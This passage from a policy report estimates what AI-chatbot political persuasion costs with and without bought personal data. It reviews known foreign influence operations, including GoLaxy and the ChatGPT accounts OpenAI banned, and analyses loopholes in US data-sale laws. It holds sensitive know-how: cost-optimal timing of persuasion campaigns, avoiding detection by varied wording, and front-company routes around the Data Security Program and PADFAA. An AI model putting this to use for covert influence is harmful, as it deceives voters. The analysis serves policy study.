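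Cheap audience segments can be better value than named records, even when they are inaccurate. The segments that Neumann, Tucker and Whitfield tested added about 0.13 cents to the price of an ad, and those for people aged 35 to 44 were 32% accurate, compared with 18% by chance. For the ad in this example, persuading one person in that age group would cost about $556 without data and $321 with the segment. The advertising platform may also offer similar targeting based on its own data.

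A list also saves money if it identifies people who are easier to persuade. In the British experiments, people who initially disagreed with the AI shifted their views about 1.6 times as much as the average participant. If the same ratio applied to the five-cent ad, a perfect list of opponents would be worth up to three cents a name. On issues that divide the parties, a free voter file with party registration might be a rough substitute for that list.

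### What cheaper AI changes

*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given score on an AI test has been falling about 13-fold a year. In one case, the cost of answering a science question fell from 30 cents to 0.04 cents in under 18 months, with the same score. The cost of a given level of performance falls by 66% a quarter at first, slowing to 32% a quarter two years later.

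The tests in Roodman's *The plunging price of thought* (2026) cover mathematics, science and games such as chess, so costs may fall at a different rate for persuasive conversation. The rate also varies greatly by test. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier work in which the cost of solving problems fell 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics benchmark and 3.23-fold on another.

Even the fastest decline in model prices makes little difference to the chatbot's total cost. Running the model accounts for five cents of the $2.64 per conversation, or $1 of the $53 per persuaded person. A 13-fold fall in that price would bring the total per persuaded person down to about $52. Cheaper models don't lower the price of a record or an ad, and ads tend to become more expensive as an election approaches and campaigns compete for space.

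The largest saving from AI comes from replacing people. At Musser's midpoint wage, a troll-farm worker who spent 14 minutes on a conversation would cost about $1.28, compared with five cents for the model. Even if the worker were as persuasive as the model, the cost per persuaded person would be $77 instead of $53, and the worker would probably be less persuasive. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found that ordinary people hired online moved opinion by 4.7 points and elite competitive debaters by 8.3, while AI moved it 4.6 points further than the debaters.

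More persuasive models may reduce costs more than cheaper models would. In 2026 experiments with newer models, Chen and colleagues found that chatbots were about one and a half times as persuasive as a campaign video on the tuition question. The 2025 estimates are based on the two being equally persuasive, which is out of date. If the effect measured a month later grew in the same proportion, from 5 points to 7.5, the chatbot's cost would fall from $53 to about $35. The data would still have to improve persuasion by the same percentage as before to be worth buying.

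An operator that knew the election date could save far more by waiting until just before the vote than by buying data to tailor its messages. Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed participants again five to ten months after their conversations and found that the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 on an agreement scale. These points aren't shares of people persuaded, but treating them that way gives a rough idea of the cost. At $2.64 per conversation, persuading one person would cost about $20 just before a vote and $139 if the conversations took place months earlier.

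### Costs and aims outside the formula

The formula leaves out the cost of running fake accounts and hiding who controls them. Musser notes that these accounts often cost more to maintain than the posts cost to write. Omitting account costs makes data look like a worse investment than it is, because tailoring also gets more out of the money spent on accounts. If these costs added $5 to each conversation, raising the total from $2.64 to $7.64, a 12-cent record would need to improve persuasion by only 1.6% to pay for itself, provided the operator bought it after the person replied.

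Detection adds costs. Musser assumed that a propagandist caught by an AI company would need half an hour to two hours of work to get back online, at an average cost of $6.84. Losing an established network of social media accounts would be far more expensive. Investigators often find fake accounts by looking for identical text, so tailored messages might help prevent this loss, but a language model can also vary the wording without any data about the recipients.

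The formula also doesn't account for the effects of repeated contact. Velez and colleagues surveyed their participants in seven of the eight weeks of covert persuasion and found no clear sign that its effect grew over time. They paid people up to $32 each to keep using the chatbot. An operator that had to pay the same for a one-point change in support would spend up to $3,200 per persuaded person. A company whose chatbot people already used would avoid this expense but risk losing customers.

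The public may also resent political outreach by AI. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, asked 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in Britain to judge descriptions of political outreach. People in both countries found outreach by an AI chatbot less acceptable than outreach by a human, saw it as a greater threat to their autonomy, and trusted the organisation behind it less. They reacted similarly to outreach that openly aimed to persuade instead of inform. Participants only read about the outreach, however, and these attitudes do not necessarily make the messages less effective. In one of their 2025 experiments, Chen and colleagues found that a chatbot was equally persuasive whether it introduced itself as an AI or claimed to be human.

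Resentment of the messages could hurt or help a foreign operator, depending on whom voters blame. If they discover that a foreign government is behind the messages, they may turn against the position it was promoting. But if the operator impersonates a candidate, the resentment could help it, because the candidate would lose the voters' trust.

Some operations do not need lasting changes of opinion, because they only want people to donate, sign a petition or attend a protest. In another experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, AI raised donations to a charity by 21 pence out of a £1 bonus, compared with seven pence for professional fundraisers. About four and a half months later, the effect on a new decision to donate was undetectable, but the charity already had the money from the first.

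An operator trying to distract people from a subject mainly needs a large volume of posts and would have little reason to buy data on the readers. Musser suggests that fully automated posting may be good enough for this purpose. For an operator trying to intimidate a single activist, one accurate location record could be worth thousands of dollars.

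## What data known foreign operations have used

In most of the foreign operations that investigators have documented, staff posted in public, let a platform choose who saw an advertisement, or compiled files on influential people. The cost estimates in the previous section are instead for an operator that buys a record for each person it approaches. The clearest case of a company buying data on most of an electorate is Cambridge Analytica, which was British but worked for American campaigns.

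### Russia's Internet Research Agency

The Internet Research Agency (IRA), a company closely linked to the Russian government, ran social media accounts that posed as Americans before the 2016 presidential election. Its staff could post tweets without knowing who would read them. Most people who saw the IRA's tweets followed someone who had retweeted them, rather than the IRA's own accounts.

The agency also advertised on Facebook. In 2018, Democrats on the House Intelligence Committee published about 3,500 of its ads, along with targeting settings such as location, age and interests. Facebook showed the ads to users who matched these settings, so the platform supplied the targeting data.

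*Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter* (Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues, 2023) linked surveys of 1,496 American Twitter users to the posts in their feeds. The agency's posts appeared in the feeds of an estimated 32 million Americans in the eight months before the 2016 election. But 1% of users, or about 15 people in this sample, accounted for 70% of the exposures. Strong Republicans had about nine times as many of the posts in their feeds as Democrats or independents did. In the last month of the campaign, the average feed contained four posts a day from the agency, compared with 106 from national news media and 35 from politicians.

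The researchers found no meaningful relationship between exposure to the posts and changes in people's attitudes, polarisation or votes. Their central estimate was that exposure was associated with a 0.18-point lower vote for Trump, with a 90% interval from 1.15 points lower to 0.78 points higher. The top of that range is about the size of Trump's 0.77-point margin in Wisconsin, so the study is good evidence against a large effect but can't rule out one that would matter in a very close state. The study is observational, and its estimates depend heavily on the few people who saw most of the posts. It does not cover the Facebook ads or the hacking of Democratic emails.

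The agency's tweets mostly reached people who already supported Trump, so better data might have helped it reach undecided voters. But it would have had to use a list of those voters for ads, emails or texts, because it could not direct public tweets to the people on the list.

### Cambridge Analytica

Cambridge Analytica was the brand name of a group of companies run from London, whose main firm was SCL Elections. Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, seized the group's computers and reported its final conclusions in a letter to Parliament. ICO (2020) found that the group had bought large amounts of commercially available personal data, mostly about American voters. The letter lists some of the datasets the group held in September 2015.

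| Data | People covered | Data points per person | Total data points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voter files from L2 and DataTrust | 160 million | About 50 | 8 billion |
| Consumer data from Acxiom and Infogroup | 160 million | About 500 | 80 billion |
| Consumer data from DataTrust | 100 million | 3,000 | 300 billion |
| Facebook likes | 30 million | 570 | 17 billion |
| Personality inventories | 30 million | 10 | 0.3 billion |

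Cambridge Analytica's marketing claimed "over 5,000 data points per individual" on 230 million American adults, which the regulator thought may have been an exaggeration. At most 30 million people could have appeared in every row of the table, and each of them would have had about 4,130 data points. The average across all 230 million adults is about 1,760. Another estimate in the letter puts the purchased data at over 130 billion data points, which implies an even lower average.

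About 94% of the data points in the table come from consumer files, although the scandal made the company famous for its Facebook data. The consumer files weren't necessarily more useful, since liking a page called "Re-elect President Obama in 2012" reveals more about a person's politics than a broker can infer from hundreds of purchases.

The Facebook data came from Aleksandr Kogan, an academic at Cambridge University. About 300,000 people used his personality quiz app, which also collected data on their Facebook friends, for a total of up to 87 million people. Kogan's company predicted personality traits from people's likes and matched about 30 million of the profiles to American voters by name, date of birth and location. Cambridge Analytica could then see a voter's address, voting record, likely party and predicted personality in one place. It used standard open-source software to compute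 more scores and find clusters of similar people that campaigns could target with ads.

This was selection, perhaps with some tailoring to groups. Language models that could have written a different ad for each voter did not yet exist. The ICO believed the predictions were probably much less accurate for people whose data had not been used to build the models, and it found messages in which the company's staff doubted the predictions. It could not determine which of Kogan's data, if any, a particular campaign had used, and it did not measure whether the ads changed anyone's vote. It also found no evidence that the company had worked on Britain's EU referendum beyond some early enquiries and a limited analysis of UKIP membership data.

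The case is strong evidence for the first premise, that a foreign operator can obtain the data. A company based in London used ordinary suppliers to assemble files on more than half of American adults. But it worked for American political clients, so brokers had an obvious explanation for its orders, whereas a Chinese or Russian agency would have had to invent one.

### Zhenhua's database of important people

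In 2020, newspapers reported on a leaked database that Shenzhen Zhenhua, a Chinese data company, had compiled on people around the world. The company listed military, security and intelligence bodies among its clients. Balding and Potter examined the files in *Chinese Open Source Data Collection, Big Data, And Private Enterprise Work*. The files came from a source connected to the company and covered 2.4 million people. Most were people the Chinese state might consider influential or useful, such as politicians and their relatives, military personnel, academics, technology executives and, for less obvious reasons, organised crime figures.

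Zhenhua seems to have copied much of the data from Facebook, Twitter and LinkedIn. Another large part came from Factiva, a news archive that Dow Jones sells by subscription. Balding and Potter believed the company had used Factiva without authorisation, but were not certain. They estimated that 10% to 20% of the data was not easily available from public sources, and suspected some of it came from hacking.

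The database scored people by importance and mapped their families, careers and contacts. An official could use it to prepare for a meeting or choose which commentator to approach. Balding and Potter found no direct evidence that an agency had used it to write messages or run a campaign. They inferred its likely use from its design and the company's clients. The database covered so few people from each country that it would have been a poor tool for reaching a whole public.

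One paper suggests that companies like Zhenhua also bought data. *Evaluating the Utility of Global Data Collection by Chinese Firms* (Thorne, 2020) mentions in a note that some of the Chinese companies then in the news allegedly bought part of their data from North American providers. The note does not name the buyers or sellers, or establish whether any of the data reached the Chinese government.

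Some of these companies could have benefited from better data on Americans. Thorne examined a report by TRS, a Chinese company whose clients appear to include the Ministry of State Security. The report, on the 2020 Black Lives Matter protests, drew on more than 23.5 million messages and articles about events in the United States. Only 0.03%, about 7,000, came from Twitter, while more than 60% came from the Chinese services Weibo and WeChat. TRS may have had better data that it kept out of its public reports.

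### "Precise communication"

The Chinese Communist Party has openly adopted the idea of tailoring propaganda to its audience. *1 Key for 1 Lock* (Thorne, 2022), a study published by the security company Recorded Future, traces this idea, called "precise communication", through party texts, academic articles and procurement records. Chinese officials borrowed it from advertising, where companies divide customers into segments and write for each one. It had become party policy by about 2017.

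Most of the examples concern countries and broad groups, not individuals. Two researchers in Beijing advised propagandists to tell Hungarians about Chinese technology and how Chinese businesses contribute to the local economy, and to avoid treating Latvia as a former socialist partner. An official can write such messages without any personal data after reading a few books about each country.

Chinese state media pay for data about foreigners, but much of it comes from surveys. In 2021 China Media Group, the state broadcaster, sought a contractor to survey at least 500 people in each of 52 countries. Its budget of about $1.2 million allowed up to $46 per respondent, nearly 400 times the 12 cents that the Duke University team paid for some of its records on American service members. The broadcaster wanted to know whether people watched and trusted its programmes, which data brokers' files would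 not show. International market research firms, including Kantar, have also surveyed foreign opinion of China for a think tank under the Communist Party's propaganda department.

Foreign governments can also reach chosen audiences through platforms' own advertising tools. Recorded Future describes contracts between at least two Chinese government tourism departments and Beijing Yiqilian, an advertising agency and official partner of Facebook and Google. Facebook's tools let such an agency choose audiences by age, gender, interests, behaviour and location. The known contracts were for promoting tourism. Recorded Future thinks political messages are almost certainly distributed the same way, but it does not document a political campaign that used these tools. Its view is plausible because the tools work the same way for any subject.

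In 2022, the study also predicted that the party would "seek to leverage advertising data". Some Chinese experts doubted that China could achieve even the simpler goal of a separate approach for each country. In 2021 Hu Zhengrong, who headed a leading state institute for media research, and a co-author wrote that the policy had fallen short because of limited staff, money and distribution channels. Cheaper writing would ease the staff shortage, but buying a population dataset would not provide a channel to foreign audiences.

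### GoLaxy

GoLaxy is a Beijing company that grew out of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, the state research organisation. In April 2025 a security researcher sent Brett Goldstein of Vanderbilt University a link to 399 pages of its internal documents. Goldstein and his colleague Brett Benson described the documents that August in a New York Times essay, which The Salt Lake Tribune (2025) also carried. They wrote that GoLaxy "is already undertaking such operations", meaning the use of AI to insert propaganda unnoticed into everyday online discussion.

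Axios could not verify the documents when it published *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era*, and GoLaxy denied the claims. Goldstein and Benson have since put the archive online in *The GoLaxy Documents*, so outsiders can now examine it. Doublethink Lab, a Taiwanese research group that studies Chinese influence, has also analysed the files. The Online Citizen's *Leaked documents expose China's AI-powered surveillance and influence network targeting Taiwan* describes the group's findings in detail.

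GoLaxy called its main product the GoPro Intelligent Propaganda System. The system was meant to monitor political events and opinion online, identify people to target, generate text for particular audiences, and distribute it through hundreds of fake accounts. This description comes from pitch materials, apparently for senior leaders of the Academy, so it may exaggerate what the system could do, as Cambridge Analytica's marketing did. The company's listed clients included the Taiwan Affairs Office and a Chinese military unit responsible for psychological operations against Taiwan.

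#### The Taiwanese records

The GoLaxy documents describe about 23 million Taiwanese household registration records from closed databases. Taiwan has about 23 million people, so this may be the closest thing to a population dataset held by a company that builds tools for foreign propaganda. The dataset is probably not commercial, since household registration is a government record and "closed" could mean that GoLaxy stole the data, got it from a Chinese agency or bought it from criminals.

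A similar file was for sale in 2022. The Diplomat's *Mass Data Leaks Sound Alarm About Taiwan's Cybersecurity* (2023) reported that a seller on a hacking forum was offering 23.57 million household registration records, apparently stolen from Taiwan's interior ministry. The seller posted 200,000 of them as proof, including details of senior officials' homes. The match in numbers is weak evidence that GoLaxy had this file, because any complete copy of the register would be about the same size. If GoLaxy did buy it, rules for data brokers would not have stopped the purchase, because no broker would have been involved.

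An operator could use the register to find out where people live and who belongs to the same household. To message them online, the operator would also have to match their names to social media accounts. According to the Taipei Times (2026), GoLaxy's system was designed to link real people to online activity, and the documents identify about 5,000 key accounts as targets. Even if GoLaxy had matched each account to a different Taiwanese resident, it would have linked only about 0.02% of the people in the register.

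#### Whom GoLaxy planned to reach

The rest of the Taiwan database covered influential people and organisations. It held detailed files on 170 politicians, including President William Lai and his predecessor, Tsai Ing-wen, and records of 75 parties, about 13,000 religious groups and nearly 24,000 civic associations. A user could ask which politicians were leading anti-China campaigns in a particular place. For another project, GoLaxy planned to draw this kind of data from newspapers, where it is free. The company would collect at least 50,000 news articles and sort the people in them into hardliners, friends, swing figures and neutrals, with at least 1,000 key people in each category.

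The company claimed to have done something similar in Hong Kong around the time of the 2020 national security law, filtering 180,000 Twitter users to find about 3,000 key actors and more than 100 opinion leaders. This method selects people from public data. A consumer file would not identify them, because a broker's record rarely shows whose posts other people repeat.

GoLaxy also planned less individual tailoring than press accounts sometimes suggest. The Record's *The GoLaxy papers* describes personas "handcrafted for a single target", but the project that Doublethink Lab describes would create at least 100 virtual characters, speaking Mandarin, Taiwanese or English and following about ten scripted scenarios. If 100 characters addressed all of Taiwan, there would be one for every 230,000 people. A language model could still adapt each conversation to the person who replied, but it would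 use the reply rather than the household register to do so.

GoLaxy's template for American elections was a dashboard with data on all members of the 117th Congress (2021 to 2023), more than 4,000 other political figures, 5,000 journalists and 11,000 academic experts and researchers. That is roughly 20,500 people, or fewer than one in 10,000 American adults. Among earlier reports, Defense One's *Documents detail China's AI-powered propaganda push* (2025) mentioned at least 117 sitting lawmakers and The Record mentioned 117 Republicans, possibly because someone mistook the number of the Congress for a number of people. None of these versions includes a file on ordinary American voters.

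GoLaxy told the New York Times that its products were "mainly based on open-source data" and that it had not specially collected data on American officials. The first statement fits most of what the documents describe, since "mainly" allows for the Taiwanese household records. The second is hard to reconcile with the election dashboard, unless GoLaxy meant that it had collected Americans' data the same way it collected everyone else's.

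Benson suspects that China is now combining AI with the American records it stole in earlier hacks, such as the 2015 breach of the government's personnel office. The Record presents this as his interpretation and cites no passage in the documents that mentions those records. The method he and Goldstein found in the documents was collecting posts from social platforms to build psychological profiles.

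#### What the accounts were doing

Goldstein and Benson seem to have overstated GoLaxy's progress when they claimed it was already running such operations in the sophisticated form they described. For *Outsourcing Influence*, Ohlberg (2026) reviewed the leaked documents, Chinese company websites and procurement records. She reports other researchers' finding that the fake accounts in the files were in early development and did not yet seem to be used in sophisticated campaigns. Fully autonomous systems were still mostly in testing. GoLaxy had trouble creating fake personas on Facebook and complained of limited funding.

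Doublethink Lab confidently attributed only four accounts to GoLaxy. It linked two of these to the company because GoLaxy engineers had followed or befriended them. Engineers are more likely to befriend a test account than one in a live covert campaign, so the known accounts may be the least advanced. Still, showing that the system worked at scale would require identifying accounts that did more than these four.

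Ohlberg also places GoLaxy in a large Chinese industry that monitors public opinion, mainly for domestic clients such as local governments, universities and hospitals. These firms already had software for directing human commenters. She expects generative AI to help their work abroad most with language, because the industry lacks staff who write well in foreign languages. That help doesn't require any information about individual readers.

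### AI companies' evidence and the 2026 midterms

AI companies can sometimes see what an operator asks a model to write. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026) describes two groups of ChatGPT accounts that probably originated in China. The company banned both.

The people behind the first group probably worked for a private technology company with Chinese provincial governments as clients. They posed as Americans and asked ChatGPT for short comments and comic strips blaming data centres for higher electricity bills. They also posed as Chinese immigrants in the United States and tried to harass Chinese dissidents. The second group attacked American tariffs and technology policy in English, Italian, Japanese and the traditional Chinese script used in Taiwan. Its users often asked for many comments at once, specifying a character limit and a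 colloquial tone.

These requests show tailoring by language and broad group. OpenAI does not mention bought audience data in either case. The closest evidence is a work report in which the first group discussed using Facebook ads and testing different topics, formats and audiences. Facebook would have supplied the audience data for those ads, as it did for the Internet Research Agency.

OpenAI does not mention bought data, but it would have been more likely to notice operators using such data to tailor messages than to choose whom to contact. An operator that had ChatGPT write a message for one particular voter would have had to put that voter's details in the prompt, where OpenAI could have found them. But a bought list used only to decide whom to contact could have stayed on the operator's own computer. OpenAI also notes that Chinese strategy emphasises running Chinese open models locally,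 so the operations that rely most on personal data may be ones that no American company can observe.

Most of the posts OpenAI found received little or no engagement. The company placed the activity in the lowest category of a scale that measures how far an operation spreads. Low engagement on X does not rule out an effect on people who read the posts without responding, but it gives no reason to assume one.

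American campaigns made the best-documented use of AI to contact voters individually before the November 2026 midterms. They texted people through the systems that NPR and CBS News described, using legally available phone numbers and voter files. A foreign operator could try to copy the method, but the domestic examples are not evidence that one did.

Investigators may also have been less likely to notice if a foreign operation used commercial data. Axios reported in 2025 that the FBI, the State Department and the federal cybersecurity agency had cut the offices that shared information about foreign influence with companies. Even before those cuts, US intelligence agencies tracked foreign campaigns in the 2024 election but did not assess whether they worked. According to Defense One, officials said such an assessment would have required analysts to go through Americans' social media posts,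 which raised free speech concerns.

### Operators in the West and their allies

One of the clearest plans to use commercial location data for foreign influence came from a company working for Israel, an American ally. In 2025 the company, Show Faith by Works, registered in the United States as a foreign agent and proposed using phone locations to reach churchgoers with ads. In this kind of advertising, a company draws a boundary around a church, collects the advertising identifiers of phones inside it during services, and later shows ads to those phones.

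This plan is an example of selection, the use that suits location data best. The registration made the plan public, which a covert operator would avoid. The proposal shows what the company wanted to do, but not whether it bought the data or changed anyone's opinion of Israel.

The United States has run covert campaigns abroad as well. In 2024 Reuters revealed that the American military had used fake accounts during the COVID-19 pandemic to turn Filipinos against China's Sinovac vaccine. In Central Asia and the Middle East, the military adapted the campaign to Muslims by suggesting that Chinese vaccines contained pork. It could do this without records on individuals, by posting to a mostly Muslim audience. The 2022 panel on commercial data found that American intelligence agencies buy location data from around the world, but its example concerned intelligence analysis, not propaganda.

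### Whether purchases are rare or hidden

| Operation | Source of audience data | Tailoring by AI | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet Research Agency | Facebook's ad settings; none needed for public tweets | None | No meaningful link to attitudes or votes, on Twitter only |
| Cambridge Analytica | Bought consumer and voter files; Facebook data from an app | Software scored and grouped voters | None |
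| Zhenhua | Copied from platforms and a news archive; some possibly hacked | No evidence | None |
| Chinese state media | Surveys, online monitoring, platform ad tools | Mostly human adaptation to countries and groups | None independent |
| GoLaxy | Public posts and news; closed Taiwanese records | Planned, mostly in testing | None |
| Two groups of ChatGPT accounts | None reported; Facebook ads discussed | By language and broad group | Little or no engagement |
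| Show Faith by Works | Phone locations, as proposed | Unknown | Unknown |
| US military campaign on vaccines | None needed for public posts | None known | Unknown |

Cambridge Analytica is the only one of these operators known to have bought files on a large share of a population, and the only one whose offices an investigator searched. The UK Information Commissioner's Office examined 31 servers, 42 laptops and computers, and over 300,000 documents, including contracts and invoices. Researchers who only studied tweets could not have learned that the company was a customer of Acxiom.

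Finding few purchases of personal data by foreign influence operations is good evidence that such purchases are rare only if investigators can see most of what operators buy, and they usually can't. Suppose half of all operations buy personal data, but investigators discover the purchase in only a fifth of those cases. They would then find a purchase in one operation in ten, and the chance of finding none in five operations would be 0.9⁵, or 59%. If they discovered the purchase in four-fifths of those cases, the chance of finding none would be 0.6⁵, or 8%.

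In leaked files from Zhenhua and GoLaxy, investigators found mostly public data, along with some that the companies may have stolen. The files are incomplete and often omit where a record came from, so a few records could have been bought. But if broker files on American consumers had been central to either company's work, they should have appeared in Zhenhua's database of 2.4 million people or in GoLaxy's 399 pages of plans and sales material.

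Most of the operations in the table also had little practical reason to buy data, because they relied on public posts, for which a list of names and addresses is nearly useless. The exceptions were Cambridge Analytica, whose clients wanted to advertise to particular voters, and Show Faith by Works, which wanted to reach particular phones. Foreign operators may start buying more data if AI leads them to switch from public posts to texts, emails and private conversations, so the record of the past decade is a limited guide to what they will do.

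Brokers could provide better evidence than the operators' posts, because a seller normally keeps an invoice even when the buyer hides its purpose. But if the buyer was a front company, the invoice would show only that company's name, and an investigator would still have to find out who was behind it.

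## Rules against selling population data to named foreign states

The United States has two laws that forbid the sale of certain data on Americans to a short list of foreign countries, and to people and companies tied to those countries. Most other buyers can still purchase the same data. Both laws depend on who the buyer is, which is a problem because a broker that sells to a front company may never learn who wanted the data.

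President Biden began the larger one, the Data Security Program, with Executive Order 14117 of 28 February 2024, using the emergency economic powers that also support American sanctions. The Department of Justice published the rule in January 2025, and it took effect on 8 April, under President Trump. Companies had a reprieve from civil enforcement until 8 July, according to Crowell's *DOJ Data Security Program Update* (2025). The last duties, on audits and reports, followed in the autumn, and *Act before the notice arrives* (Anderson, Lim and Haylamaz, 2026) dates the rule's full effect to 6 October 2025. The department's *Data Security* describes the program as "effectively export controls" for personal data.

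### Buyers and sellers under the Data Security Program

The rule names six countries: China (including Hong Kong and Macau), Russia, Iran, North Korea, Venezuela and Cuba. The ban also applies to "covered persons", who include companies based in those countries, foreign companies at least half owned by one of those countries or its companies, residents of those countries, and the foreign employees of any of these. The Attorney General can add anyone else by name.

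Under these rules, a buyer's citizenship matters less than residence. A Russian who lives in Germany can buy freely unless he works for a covered company or government, and a Chinese citizen in Ohio counts as a U.S. person. So does a company organised solely under American law, even if an investor in Venezuela owns half of it. A foreign operator could therefore set up a firm in Delaware and buy a population dataset through it. A broker with no reason to be suspicious would not break the rules by making the sale. The Delaware firm would break them by sending the data to its owner, but enforcement would depend on someone detecting the transfer.

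The ban on "data brokerage" applies whenever the buyer did not collect the data directly from the people it describes, so it covers a supermarket that sells its own customers' records as well as specialist data brokers. The examples in the Department of Justice's *Access To U.S. Sensitive Personal Data And Government-Related Data* also apply it to advertising auctions. An American ad exchange may not give advertisers based in China the IP addresses and advertising identifiers of more than 100,000 American phones within a year. In principle, this stops much of the flow of data to Chinese and Russian companies that the Irish Council for Civil Liberties documented.

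In another example, an American company trains a chatbot on health records and licenses it to its parent in one of the six countries. If users can get the chatbot to reproduce the records, the company has in effect sold them, and the licence is illegal.

The rule is less strict for buyers from other foreign countries. The seller's contract must forbid them to resell the data to any of the six countries or to covered persons. The seller must report any known or suspected breach of this term to the Department within 14 days.

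The rules exempt financial services, telecommunications, clinical research, official US government business, and payroll and similar administration within a corporate group. They also exempt online shopping. A marketplace can send a merchant in China the names, delivery addresses and card details of its American customers, because the merchant needs them to complete the sale. A successful merchant could collect millions of American addresses this way.

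### How much data it takes

For most data, the rule applies only above a certain volume.

| Type of data | Number above which the rule applies |
|---|---|
| Human genomes | 100 people |
| Other large-scale biological data, such as proteins | 1,000 people |
| Biometric identifiers, such as faces and fingerprints | 1,000 people |
| Locations precise to within 1,000 metres | 1,000 devices |
| Health data | 10,000 people |
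| Financial data | 10,000 people |
| Personal identifiers linked to one another | 100,000 people |

The count covers twelve months of dealings between one seller and one buyer. A file that mixes several types of data is covered once it meets the lowest of their thresholds, even if the seller has removed the names or encrypted the file. The rules apply to any amount of data on locations at listed government sites, and to any amount of sensitive data that the seller markets as being about government employees or the military.

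That last provision would stop a broker from selling a Chinese company the kind of records on service members that the Duke University team bought. It would not necessarily stop the purchases the team made using a .asia domain, because a buyer in Singapore can still get the records if it signs the clause against resale.

The identifiers in the bottom row include names, phone numbers, device codes and advertising identifiers. They count only in combination, and the rule exempts contact details linked only to other contact or demographic details. A broker can therefore sell a Chinese company the names, home addresses, emails and phone numbers of all 260 million American adults. An operator planning to send AI-written texts would need these details most.

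The rule also excludes data that the public can lawfully get from government records. This exclusion appears to cover the voter file that North Carolina puts online, which lists each voter's registered party.

### PADFAA

Congress passed the other law, the *Protecting Americans' Data from Foreign Adversaries Act of 2024*, in April of that year. As Swire (2024) explains in *White Paper on Clarifying Definitions*, its core prohibition bars data brokers from giving a foreign adversary, or anyone it controls, access to sensitive data that identifies an American, whether by sale or otherwise. He notes that several of the definitions are new. The law's definitions also differ from the Justice Department's at nearly every point.

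PADFAA covers four countries, leaving out Cuba and Venezuela. It has no volume threshold, so selling one person's record can be illegal. An entity is "controlled by" an adversary if people or companies from that country own at least 20% of it, or if it is subject to their direction. This definition includes the front company in Delaware, which the Data Security Program treats as American.

PADFAA is narrower in other respects. A seller counts as a broker only if it did not collect the data directly from the people it describes, so a weather app could sell its own users' locations to a Chinese company without breaking this law. The Data Security Program would forbid the sale if the data covered more than 1,000 phones. PADFAA also has no clause on resale.

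The Federal Trade Commission enforces PADFAA, with civil penalties of up to $53,088 per violation. The Act does not specify whether selling a file on 5,000 people is one violation or 5,000. Under the Data Security Program, the maximum civil penalty is the greater of $377,700 or twice the value of the deal. Anderson and colleagues add that a wilful violation can bring a fine of $1 million and 20 years in prison.

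### One file under both laws

Suppose an American broker has a file on 90,000 Americans. Each record contains a name, an advertising identifier, and guesses at the person's politics and personality. A company in Shenzhen offers 12 cents a record for the file, or $10,800 in total.

Under the Data Security Program, the company is a covered person and the sale is data brokerage. A name linked to an advertising identifier is a regulated combination. But the data covers 90,000 people, which is below the threshold of 100,000, so the broker can go ahead. If the broker sold records on another 10,001 people to the same company within the year, it would break the rule.

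A different broker could sell those extra records legally, because the rule counts each pair of seller and buyer separately. The rule forbids evasion, so a broker could not knowingly help to split an order, but brokers that knew nothing about each other would not be breaking it. Covering every American adult this way would take almost 2,900 such files, which is hardly practical, but one file might cover the irregular voters in a few closely divided counties. The threshold therefore hinders buying data on a whole population more than it hinders buying a well-chosen list, but the cost estimates suggest that the list is usually the better purchase for a propagandist.

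PADFAA covers sensitive data regardless of how many people it describes. The Act lists 17 types of sensitive data, including religion, ethnicity, income level, military status and any information about a person under 17. The list does not include names, advertising identifiers, political opinion or personality.

The closest type on the list is information about someone's online activities over time and across websites. It would cover the browsing history from which a broker guessed Carol's politics, but probably not the guess. A catch-all adds other data that a broker sells for the purpose of identifying one of the listed types. If the Shenzhen company wanted the advertising identifiers to look up browsing histories elsewhere, the FTC might have a case. The list also begins with the word "includes", so a court might be able to add to it. The sale is probably legal, but there is some doubt.

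### Politics and personality

The Data Security Program has six categories of sensitive data: linked identifiers, precise locations, biometrics, genetic and similar biological data, health, and finances. Political opinion and personality are not among them.

Personality scores could still count as health data. Both laws cover mental health, and the Justice Department's definition mentions psychological and behavioural history, apparently meaning diagnosis and treatment. A score for openness to experience is unlikely to qualify, but one for anxiety might. If it did, the threshold would fall from 100,000 people to 10,000, making the sale to Shenzhen illegal. A broker might avoid this just by renaming the score.

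The rule's examples leave it unclear whether addresses labeled by political leaning, such as a list of likely Republicans, are regulated. In one example, a company sells one of the six countries a list of New York City addresses and describes the residents as members of that country's opposition party. The Department treats that description as enough to make the addresses regulated identifiers. In another, the seller describes the households as having watched most of a popular television series, and the addresses remain unregulated. Even the list of opposition members would be banned only if it covered more than 100,000 people, and few exile communities in one city are that large. The ban would therefore not stop a government from buying the addresses of a few hundred critics.

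Now suppose the broker also sells the 90,000 records to a reseller in Singapore. Neither law prohibits this sale, and the file is below the threshold at which the broker would need the clause against resale. A file of 110,000 people would require the clause. If the reseller then breached it by selling the data to Shenzhen, the American broker would have to report the breach once it found out. The reseller might also be violating PADFAA, whose definition of a broker does not exclude foreign firms, but the FTC would have to pursue it in Singapore. If a Chinese company owned 30% of the reseller, it would count as Chinese under PADFAA but not under the Data Security Program.

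| File and buyer | Data Security Program | PADFAA |
|---|---|---|
| The 90,000 records, to Shenzhen | Allowed | Probably allowed |
| The same fields for 110,000 people, to Shenzhen | Banned | Probably allowed |
| The 90,000 records plus religion, to Shenzhen | Allowed | Banned |
| The 90,000 records plus precise phone locations, to Shenzhen | Banned | Banned |
| The same fields for 110,000 people, to the Singapore reseller | Allowed with a clause against resale | Allowed |
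| Names, addresses and phone numbers of all American adults, to Shenzhen | Allowed | Probably allowed |
| Any of these fields for Taiwanese people in Taiwan, to Shenzhen | Allowed | Allowed |

The last row matters most outside the United States. The Data Security Program protects American citizens and permanent residents anywhere, and anyone in the United States. PADFAA protects people who reside in the United States, which may leave out American soldiers stationed in Germany. Neither law stops an American broker from selling the Chinese government a complete file on Taiwanese or German voters. Both laws also do little about buyers from friendly countries. A British company that wanted to repeat Cambridge Analytica's purchases would need to sign the clause against resale.

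### Why the government wanted the restrictions

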